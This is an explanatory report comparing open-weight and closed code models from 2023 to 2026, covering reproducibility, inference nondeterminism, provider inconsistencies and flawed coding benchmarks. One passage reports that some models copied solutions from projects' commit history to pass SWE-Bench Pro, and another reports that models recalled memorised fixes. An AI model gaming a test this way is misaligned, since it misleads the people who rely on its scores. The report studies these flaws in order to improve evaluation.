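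A larger survey, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes et al., 2025), reached a similar conclusion. It checked 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 for seven kinds of obstacle to reproducing the work, and only 13.3% had none. Access or legal problems, including closed APIs and missing licences, affected 35.9%. Missing or broken code affected 35.5%, and 32.2% did not specify the version of a model, dataset or library.

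| Share of papers with the problem | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or broken code | 44.1% | 22.8% | 31.4% |
| Access or legal barriers | 28.7% | 49.6% | 40.2% |

Researchers seem to have become better at publishing their code while relying more on services they don't control. The trend is less certain than it looks, because the 2024 and 2025 papers come mainly from three top conferences, while the earlier ones come from a wider mix of journals, conferences and preprints. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the rise in access problems to commercial APIs, which fits the other audit's figure of 69 out of 85.

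Even an official badge is a weak guide to reproducibility. The computing society ACM awards badges to papers whose materials its reviewers have checked. About a year after the award, Angermeir and colleagues found that half of the papers with the "reusable" badge no longer met its requirements, and may never have met them.

### Why the same weights give different answers

Someone who has kept the weights, the code and the prompts may still get a different answer each time. Part of this variation is deliberate, because a language model gives each possible next token a probability at every step and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text each time.

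In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that an open-weight model can answer the same request differently even at temperature 0. The company sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences followed.

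The variation starts with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1238, which it rounds to 1240.

Thinking Machines Lab showed that a model's answers to the same question vary mainly because servers process requests in batches, not because graphics processors (GPUs) finish thousands of small calculations in an unpredictable order, as many explanations claim. A GPU that multiplies the same numbers a thousand times gets exactly the same result every time. But to save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how the GPU divides its long sums into parts. This changes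 the order of addition, which slightly changes the result. The answer to one person's question therefore depends on how many other people are using the server. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can determine which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice.

The company rewrote the arithmetic so that it always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the new method was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. The developers of SGLang, a popular open-source program for serving models, have since added a similar mode, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains.

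Closed services offer less reproducibility. OpenAI lets customers set a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but promises only "(mostly) consistent output". It also returns a fingerprint of the system that produced each answer, so researchers can notice when the system changes, but they can't restore the old one.

When a researcher runs a model locally, no other users share it, which removes most of the unpredictable changes in batch size. Sending the same requests in the same batches to the same machine should produce the same output, but a colleague with another machine may get a different one. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can significantly change a model's responses. The effect was strongest in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps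 before they answer, because a rounding difference near the start can change all the reasoning that follows. Coding agents, which may work for hours, are probably just as exposed.

Quantisation adds a non-random difference. A copy stored with 4 bits per weight contains different numbers from one stored with 8, and the two common compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, give different results even at the same size. All these copies may have the same model name.

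The text that reaches the model can also differ. A model reads a conversation as one long string, with special markers that show who is speaking and where a tool's result begins. A small piece of code called the chat template assembles that string, and a model works best with the format it saw in training. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, expects the identifier of every earlier tool request to have a particular form. If another program supplies identifiers in a different form, the model may copy the mistake, and the harness can't read its next request. Moonshot's own service corrects the identifiers before they reach the model, so its customers avoid the problem.

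A study can tolerate a good deal of this variation if it measures it. Researchers can confirm that a model solves about 60% of a test without getting the same text twice, but they need to know how much the percentage changes between runs, which depends on the measure. One of the five papers in the audit used GPT-3.5 to detect security flaws in C and C++ code. Over 30 reruns of one of its set-ups, the share of correct verdicts stayed between 50% and 54%, while precision, the share of reported flaws that were real, ranged from 50% to 82%. A paper based on a single run could have reported any figure in those ranges. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that found a single run per test in 64% of 572 code benchmarks.

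### One model from a dozen providers

Researchers who use an open-weight model through an inference provider depend on that provider to run it properly. Moonshot AI noticed that users of Kimi K2 got very different results from different providers, and it built a test to compare the providers.

The test in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. One measure is how often the provider's copy decides to use a tool in the same cases as Moonshot's. Another is the share of tool requests that follow the required format, so that a harness can carry them out. These are some of the format results from 15 November 2025, for two versions of the model:

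| Service | Kimi K2 0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| vLLM (open-source program) | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| SGLang (open-source program) | 73.1% | 95.5% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

A provider that did well with one version could do badly with the other. Researchers who run the model themselves face the same risk, since many of them would use vLLM or SGLang. A 28% failure rate is serious for a coding agent, which makes many tool requests in a row. If each request independently had a 72% chance of being valid, ten in a row would all be valid only about 4% of the time.

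A perfect format score does not prove that the model is running correctly, because a provider can force every request into the right format with extra software, as Moonshot recommends. Groq scored 100% for format on the 0905 version, but its decisions about when to use a tool matched those of Moonshot's service only 69.5% of the time. Repeated runs of Moonshot's own service matched each other 84% of the time on average, and the company treats anything above 80% as acceptable.

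Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, and its test uses its own service as the standard, which is a reason for some caution. But the format errors are clear failures that anyone can check with the published sample of requests. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes one such check, an attempt to bring vLLM up to the level of the official service.

Moonshot later replaced the test with a broader one, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which it published with Kimi K2.6. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a large share of the odd benchmark scores in user reports to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's service now requires a temperature of 1.0 when the model is reasoning. The new verifier first checks that a provider enforces such settings, then runs five benchmarks. One uses very long answers to expose damage from quantisation that short tests miss, and another, SWE-bench, tests coding agents. The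 whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot has not published the SWE-bench part, the most important one for code, so outsiders can't run it. Faults in how providers run models also distort comparisons between open and closed models, which is a problem for the 2026 estimates.

A researcher who suspects that a provider has made a mistake in running an open-weight model can compare its results with those from another provider or from a copy run on a rented machine. This check isn't possible with a closed model, which has only one supplier, so providers' mistakes weaken the case for open weights less than they may seem to.

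### What a repeatable study has to record

In August 2025, Baltes and 21 colleagues first circulated guidelines for software-engineering studies that use language models, and they last revised them in June 2026. The guidelines allow closed models, but authors must report the exact version, the settings and the date of the work. They should also run an open-weight model as a baseline, so that others can repeat at least part of the study. If participants work with a particular commercial tool, a second model may be impractical, and authors should say so.

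The list below mostly follows those guidelines. The entries on batches and providers come from findings by Thinking Machines Lab and Moonshot AI.

- The exact name and version of the model and the dates of the runs. For downloaded weights, add the file's checksum, a short code that changes if the file does.
- The precision of the weights and the method of quantisation, if any.
- The program that served the model, with its version, the type and number of GPUs, and the batch size.
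- The inference provider, if another company ran the model, and the result of any check on it.
- The temperature, seed and other settings, including those left at their defaults.
- The complete prompts, the chat template, the harness with its version, and the tools it offered. One study cited in the guidelines found that the format of a prompt alone could move accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.
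- The versions of the test set and of every software library.
- The number of runs and the spread of their results.
- The model's raw replies, so that others can score them again. That is how the drop in GPT-4's code from 52% to 10% turned out to be a matter of formatting.

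## 2024 to mid-2025: DeepSeek, Qwen and the arrival of reasoning models

In March 2024, researchers at Berkeley, MIT and Cornell published LiveCodeBench, which avoids HumanEval's contamination problem by recording when each question first appeared. On new questions, the best closed models were far ahead of every open-weight model, including some that had nearly matched them on HumanEval. Open-weight models reached the level of those closed models by the end of 2024, but OpenAI had already reopened the gap in September with o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

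### Problems with a date

LiveCodeBench takes its problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, which hold regular programming contests. Each problem is labelled with the date of its contest. To test a model fairly, the team uses only problems published after the model's training data ends, or after its release if the developer gives no end date. The June 2024 version (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) had 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, with an average of 17 tests each. The team left out the hardest contest problems because nearly every model would have scored zero on them.

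The problems' publication dates also reveal contamination. A 33-billion-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. GPT-4o's LeetCode scores dropped for problems published after November 2023, when OpenAI says its training data ends. Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly level, so the training data probably included old LeetCode problems in particular. To compare models fairly, Jain and colleagues used only the 349 problems published since September 2023.

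On those problems DeepSeek's 33-billion-weight chat version scored 23.6%, 16.2 points behind GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's best model for most of that period. On HumanEval+, the stricter version of HumanEval, the gap was only 4.3 points. DeepSeek's smallest model, with 1.3 billion weights, scored 59.8% on HumanEval+, higher than the closed Gemini Pro, but only 26.3% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Closed models and open models without fine-tuning did about as well on one test as on the other. The models that did much better on HumanEval+ were mostly fine-tuned open ones, probably because their makers fine-tuned them on too narrow a range of exercises.

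Three open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 70B, Mistral AI's Mixtral and DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter model, matched or beat the second tier of closed models: GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet. The best of the three, Llama 3 70B, scored 28.3%, about 11 points below GPT-4 Turbo.

The lead was wider when models had to repair their own mistakes. After seeing the error message from a failed attempt, GPT-4 Turbo raised its score on medium problems from 24.5% to 36.9%, while Gemini Pro went only from 8.5% to 9.4%. Coding agents make such repairs repeatedly, so the result was an early sign of where open-weight models would struggle next.

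A problem's publication date shows that a model has not seen it only if the model was trained before that date. A model trained in 2026 may have seen all 511 problems, so the team keeps adding new ones, and scores from different periods are not comparable. Contest puzzles are also a small part of programming.

### From DeepSeek-Coder to DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released its first code models in November 2023. *DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of models with 1.3 to 33 billion weights, trained from scratch on two trillion tokens. Earlier open models had mostly learned from single files. DeepSeek instead ordered each project's files so that a file came after the ones it depended on, which let the models learn how code in one file uses code in another. The models were also trained to fill in a missing passage from the text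 on both sides, as a code editor's autocomplete does. The licence allowed unrestricted commercial use.

The second version, in June 2024, was much larger. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion weights but uses only 21 billion of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides much of the model into blocks and sends each token through a few of them, so a model can store a lot without needing much computation per token. DeepSeek trained it on 10.2 trillion tokens and raised the number of programming languages it covers to 338. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) reports that it beat GPT-4 Turbo, and VentureBeat put that claim in its headline. It was true on some tests:

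| | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.2% | 88.2% | 84.9% |
| Aider | 73.7% | 63.9% | 68.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 43.4% | 45.7% | 34.6% |
| SWE-bench | 12.7% | 18.3% | 11.7% |

Aider is an open-source program that lets a model edit a user's files, and its test measures whether the model can complete small Python exercises by editing existing files correctly. SWE-bench here means the original set of GitHub repairs, from which OpenAI later selected SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was ahead on short exercises, slightly behind on contest problems, and clearly behind on repairs, but it was the first open-weight model to pass 10% on SWE-bench. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, scored slightly higher than it on several tests.

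Meta followed in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, a general-purpose model that reached its scores mainly through size. It uses all 405 billion weights for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. It scored 89.0% on HumanEval, level with the best closed models, but DeepSeek later measured it at 24.5% on the harder SWE-bench Verified, compared with 38.8% for GPT-4o.

The Chinese internet company Alibaba released its Qwen2.5-Coder models between September and November 2024, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. It started from its general Qwen2.5 models and continued training on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code and text about code. Some of this data came from an earlier Qwen model that wrote programs, of which Alibaba kept only those that ran. By Alibaba's account, the 32-billion version scored 73.7% on Aider's test, about level with GPT-4o and equal to DeepSeek-Coder-V2,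 which has seven times as many weights. After quantisation it fits on one good consumer graphics card, which made it popular with people who wanted to run a code model at home.

DeepSeek-V3, released on 26 December 2024, closed most of the remaining gap with GPT-4o. It has 671 billion weights, uses 37 billion of them per token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which saves memory and time. It estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million in GPU rental, excluding staff and all earlier experiments. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V3 scored 42.0%, above GPT-4o but below the 50.8% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the closed model that many programmers preferred at the time.

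Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* names Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 as the first downloadable models comparable to GPT-4. They got there at very different cost. Epoch AI estimates a model's training computation by multiplying the tokens it trained on by the weights it uses per token, and then by six, because each token costs about two operations per weight to process and four more to learn from. Applied to the models above, the rule gives the following (the Qwen figure covers only its training on code):

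| Model | Release | Weights | Used per token | Training tokens | Operations (10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | November 2023 | 33 billion | 33 billion | 2 trillion | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | June 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 10.2 trillion | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | November 2024 | 32 billion | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 |
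| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 |

OpenAI keeps such details secret for GPT-4, but Epoch AI roughly estimates the figure at 21, with a plausible range from 8 to 44. DeepSeek-V3 probably needed less than half as much computation as GPT-4, and it needed about a twelfth as much as Llama.

### A year behind, by Epoch AI's count

People who followed open-weight models closely in 2024 disagreed widely about how far behind they were. That autumn Air Street Press, the publishing arm of an investment firm, wrote that the gap "appears to be no more", based on Llama 3.1 405B. In early November Epoch AI published a report that put the best open models about a year behind the best closed ones.

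TIME reported that Epoch compared hundreds of notable models released since 2018. Epoch looked at when open and closed models reached the same benchmark scores and how much computation was used to train them, since more computation has usually meant more ability. Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts the lag in Epoch's report at 5 to 22 months depending on the task, so the one-year figure covers a wide spread. The tasks were mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, so the estimate concerns general ability and provides little direct evidence about code.

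On code alone, how long open models took to match GPT-4 depends heavily on which scores one accepts. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) found that Meta's Llama models took 13 months to match GPT-4 on HumanEval, which points to Llama 3 in April 2024. By its developers' own figures, WizardCoder had passed GPT-4 on the same test after only five months. If GPT-4's score is taken as the 88.4% that Liu and colleagues measured, the first Llama model to match it was the 405-billion-parameter version, after 16 months. That agrees with Epoch's figure, although Epoch's comes from a different test.

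Epoch expected the gap to shrink quickly and considered the delay useful because it gave governments time to study what closed models could do before anyone could download a model with the same abilities. TIME added that the gap might narrow further if Meta released Llama 4 openly. Meta did so in April 2025, but the model was disappointing. DeepSeek had already done far more to narrow the gap that January. Epoch has since switched to a single index of general ability, and in October 2025 it put the average lag on that index at three months.

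### What o1 did differently

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview. Earlier models could write out their steps when prompted, but OpenAI trained o1 to do it well through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. o1's answers tend to improve the longer it reasons, so OpenAI could get better results by using more computation on each answer as well as on training. Epoch AI counted this among the main drivers of progress in 2024.

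Given a programming problem, an ordinary model starts writing the function immediately and usually doesn't correct a wrong choice made in the first line. A reasoning model writes a long draft before its answer. In the draft, it may propose a simple method, work out that the method would be too slow for a million items, switch to another, and then trace the code on the problem's example. If the result doesn't match, it looks for the mistake and tries again. LiveCodeBench had tested self-repair by giving models an error message, and much of that repair now happened before they submitted anything.

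The gains on contest problems were large. OpenAI reported that in simulated Codeforces contests GPT-4o outperformed 11% of human competitors, o1-preview 62%, and the finished o1 89%. Outside code, Epoch AI found that o1 scored 20 points higher than the best downloadable model of the time, Microsoft's Phi-4, on a test of hard science questions, and 29 points higher on difficult mathematics.

When DeepSeek-V3 was released, it nearly matched GPT-4o, which was then seven months old, but it didn't reason like o1. On the general index that yaroslavvb uses, V3 had the widest lag of any leading open-weight model, at 9.8 months.

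OpenAI also showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning. That kept competitors from training on the reasoning directly, the way they had trained on ChatGPT's answers in 2023.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview. R1 shows its full reasoning, and its licence lets anyone train other models on its outputs. DeepSeek also published R1's training method, but not the training data.

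DeepSeek built R1 from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which had not been trained for conversation. In an experiment called R1-Zero, it applied reinforcement learning to this base model without any worked examples of reasoning. The problems had answers that a program could check, such as a known mathematical result or code that had to pass tests. The model made several attempts at each problem, and the algorithm adjusted the weights to favour attempts that scored above the group's average. If four attempts out of sixteen passed the tests, for example, those four became more likely and the other twelve less likely. During training, the model's reasoning grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own steps without being shown how.

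R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning again with an extra reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct, readable solutions, added about 200,000 ordinary examples such as writing and translation tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set. A final round of reinforcement learning covered general requests as well as checkable problems.

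DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on the same 800,000 examples. The resulting 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored 57.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 32.9% for GPT-4o. Models trained to imitate ChatGPT in 2023 had mostly learned its style, but training on hundreds of thousands of correct solutions, each with its full reasoning, transferred skill, at least on problems of this kind.

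DeepSeek's own tests set R1 beside the December 2024 version of o1:

| | GPT-4o (closed) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 (closed) | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 32.9% | 38.9% | 36.2% | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| Aider, six languages | 16.0% | 45.3% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.8% | 50.8% | 42.0% | 48.9% | 49.2% |

R1 matched o1 on contest problems, and both were far ahead of non-reasoning models. R1 was 8.4 points behind o1 on Aider's newer and harder test, which covers six programming languages. Reasoning helped much less on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, still had the highest score. Fixing a bug in a large project depends on finding the right files and editing them carefully, and neither o1 nor R1 was trained mainly for that. R1 also had no proper support for tool calls until DeepSeek updated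 it in May, so it was a poor fit for the coding agents that were about to become popular.

An analysis from that January, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

### Eleven months on, on unfamiliar problems

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that R1 was 12.1 points behind o1 on a combined score from the main tests of the reasoning era. The May 2025 update of R1 closed that gap, eight and a half months after o1-preview. The score measures general reasoning, not code, and its tests include a mathematics competition and a very hard exam.

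WeirdML, which does test code, gives a less favorable picture. Models write machine-learning programs for 19 deliberately strange datasets, where a standard recipe fails and the model has to work out what the data looks like. The model gets five attempts per run, and only the accuracy of the best one counts. The final score is an average over tasks, usually with five runs of each.

The post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compared all the major models since GPT-4 on WeirdML in August 2025. Llama 3.1 405B had matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release. R1 was the first capable open-weight reasoning model, but neither it nor its May update matched o1-preview. The Chinese models Qwen3 (Alibaba), Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) and GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) roughly matched DeepSeek but did not surpass it. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open-weight model had matched it on this test,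 and OpenAI had moved further ahead with o3 in April.

Eleven months is a minimum, because the lag was still growing when the post appeared. It was already longer than the eight and a half months that Cloutier and colleagues found, and a likely reason is that WeirdML's tasks are unfamiliar. Developers can train a model on thousands of problems like those in well-known exams and contests, but they have little similar material for WeirdML. The post calls its conclusions tentative because they depend on a handful of models and 19 tasks, so one very good open-weight release could have changed them.

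The newsletter Interconnects reports that open-weight models are very far behind on a few unusual tests, such as WeirdML, but unexpectedly strong on many others. It suggests that the leading Chinese developers pay slightly more attention to benchmarks than the American closed labs do, but rejects the idea that their success is mostly overfitting.

Estimates still differ on whether the gap has grown or shrunk since around R1's release. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post that combines many benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest around R1 and has grown since, although developers reported some of its 2023 and 2024 scores themselves. On yaroslavvb's index, the lag has shrunk since DeepSeek-V3, to between 2 and 3.5 months.

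## Mid-2025 to spring 2026: open models that work as coding agents

In February 2025 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, which lets its Claude models work in a programmer's terminal. Early versions of GitHub Copilot suggested the next few lines of code. Claude Code could take a request to fix a bug, search the project for the right files, edit them, run the tests and try again if they failed. OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode could soon do similar work, and the makers of open-weight models began training their models for it.

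A model that writes good functions can still fail at repository work. A HumanEval problem gives the model everything it needs in a few lines, but in a repository the model has to choose which of several hundred files to open, keep track of what it has read, and request tools in exactly the format its harness accepts. For the May 2025 update of R1, DeepSeek reported 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified with a harness called Agentless, which leads the model through a fixed series of steps. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, measured 33% with Epoch AI's own tools. Some of the models they ran often could not call the tools at all, and every such failure counted as an unsolved task. DeepSeek's January figures had put R1 only 1.6 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this test, so changing the harness could easily shift a score by more than the gap between an open-weight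 model and a closed one.

### How SWE-bench Verified works

SWE-bench, published in 2023, is built from accepted pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that fixed reported problems. The model must fix the same problem without seeing the tests used to check its repair. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after the repair. Others already passed and should still pass, which catches repairs that break something else.

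Many of these tasks were unfair. In one, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn asked why the "copy" parameter had no effect. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* shows the hidden test, which checks for a warning in one exact wording that no programmer could be expected to guess. For the Verified version, OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each one, and kept 500.

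Those 500 tasks are a narrow sample of programming. Brand and Denain point out that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django, and that half date from 2020 or earlier. An Amazon analysis they cite classes 87% as bug fixes. Fixes that an engineer could make within 15 minutes change five lines on average, and even those that would take one to four hours change only 50 on average.

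### Why its scores lost their value

In June 2025 Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They had checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading agents could solve, and judged 14 of them invalid. In OpenAI's audit of February 2026, at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is a sixth of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks in the same way.

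The most common fault was tests that depend on details missing from the task description. One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is to add support for type hints. Its tests import a function named get_annotation, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In a task from the mathematics library sympy, the tests cover three separate problems, only one of which is in the description.

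Some models passed such tests anyway, because the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled that Django 4.1 had introduced the edit_only parameter, which the tests need but the description doesn't require. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or descriptions from memory.

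OpenAI had a commercial reason to abandon the test, since, as The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes, contamination can inflate rivals' scores, especially those of open models. But OpenAI's evidence also counted against its own models, and Epoch AI, which sells no model, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Scores can also change substantially without any change to the model. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, the models it reran did significantly better.

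### Patches that pass and patches that maintainers accept

Tests check what code does, but a project's maintainers also care whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often test results agree with maintainers' judgements.

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from Epoch AI's runs of five closed models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the code. They accepted each patch or asked for changes,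 and gave their reason.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already accepted. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches are accepted on 34% of the tasks therefore scores 50%.

On that scale, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 points below the automatic ones, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Many of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the problem.

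METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether real usefulness is growing more slowly than the automatic scores.

The study does not prove that the agents cannot produce acceptable work. They had one attempt and no reviewer comments, while human contributors usually revise a patch after feedback. METR expects that better prompting could remove many of the faults. However, it also asked reviewers to overlook missing tests, which made the assessment easier for the models.

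METR tested no open-weight models, so it is still unclear whether maintainers would judge their patches better or worse than those from closed models. Models with similar test scores can differ in code quality. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 61 and 63 patches that passed the tests, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality.

### SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench

Developers turned to two harder tests, Terminal-Bench and the data company Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro. The non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) moved its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro and ran every model in the same set-up, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

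SWE-Bench Pro soon ran into the same problems as its predecessor. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped the test because some models had copied solutions from a project's commit history, the record of all changes to its code. Epoch AI deletes the later history from its copies of SWE-bench Verified to prevent this. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of all the tasks, estimated that 15% to 24% of them are unsolvable.

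OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. Most faults were familiar, such as tests that check for details the task doesn't state. But the engineers also found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Lax tests raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, so adding a fixed number of points can't correct an old result.

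### From Kimi K2 to DeepSeek V4

In July 2025 three Chinese companies released open-weight models for agent work. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them per token. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder uses 35 billion of its 480 billion, and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 uses 32 billion of its 355 billion. The Shanghai company MiniMax followed with its M2 series, and Mistral AI, the main European contributor, released Devstral 2 in December 2025. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was the largest of these models, with 1.6 trillion weights and 49 billion used per token.

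The makers' own scores are hard to compare because the makers chose their own harnesses. Vals AI ran many of these models on SWE-bench Verified in one harness, mini-SWE-agent:

| Open-weight model | Released | Score | Best closed model on the list at that time | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 60.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 70.0% | 9.8 |
| Devstral 2 | December 2025 | 62.8% | Claude Opus 4.5, 76.4% | 13.6 |
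| MiniMax-M2.5 | February 2026 | 74.2% | Claude Opus 4.6, 78.2% | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 76.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 78.8% | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | 77.4% | GPT-5.5, 82.6% | 5.2 |

In early April the best open-weight model was 2.4 points behind the best closed one, and by the end of the month the gap had grown to 5.2 points. Small differences in this table mean little, given the faults in the test. For example, MiniMax released M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7 in that order, and they scored 74.8%, 74.2% and 73.8%.

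Open-weight models had nearly caught up on small repairs but trailed on longer ones. On the 194 tasks that a person could finish in under 15 minutes, DeepSeek V4 solved 88% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, also from April 2026, solved 90%. On the 42 tasks that would take a person one to four hours, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.1 each solved 45%, and Opus 4.7 solved 64%.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, judged that V4 Pro underdelivered for its size and that the smaller V4 Flash, with 284 billion weights, was more impressive. A US government evaluation of V4 found that the gap was widening, but others who have measured the gap dispute this.

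### GLM-5.1 and the lead of 0.7 points

When Z.ai released GLM-5.1 in April 2026, it announced the best score yet on SWE-Bench Pro, the test that OpenAI was then recommending. The model card, *GLM-5.1*, gives Z.ai's own measurements and sets them beside those of three closed models:

| | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 58.4 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 54.2 |
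| NL2Repo (writing a whole repository) | 42.7 | 41.3 | 49.8 | 33.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, in the harness Terminus-2 | 63.5 | – | 65.4 | 68.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, best score reported by a maker | 69.0 | 75.1 | – | – |

GLM-5.1 leads GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro by 0.7 points, or about five of the 731 tasks. OpenAI later estimated that about 220 of those tasks are broken. The model card does not specify the harness used for SWE-Bench Pro, and at least one closed model is ahead of GLM-5.1 on the other two tests. At most, the figures show that GLM-5.1 tied with the best closed models on one faulty test, which was still a good result for a model that anyone could download.

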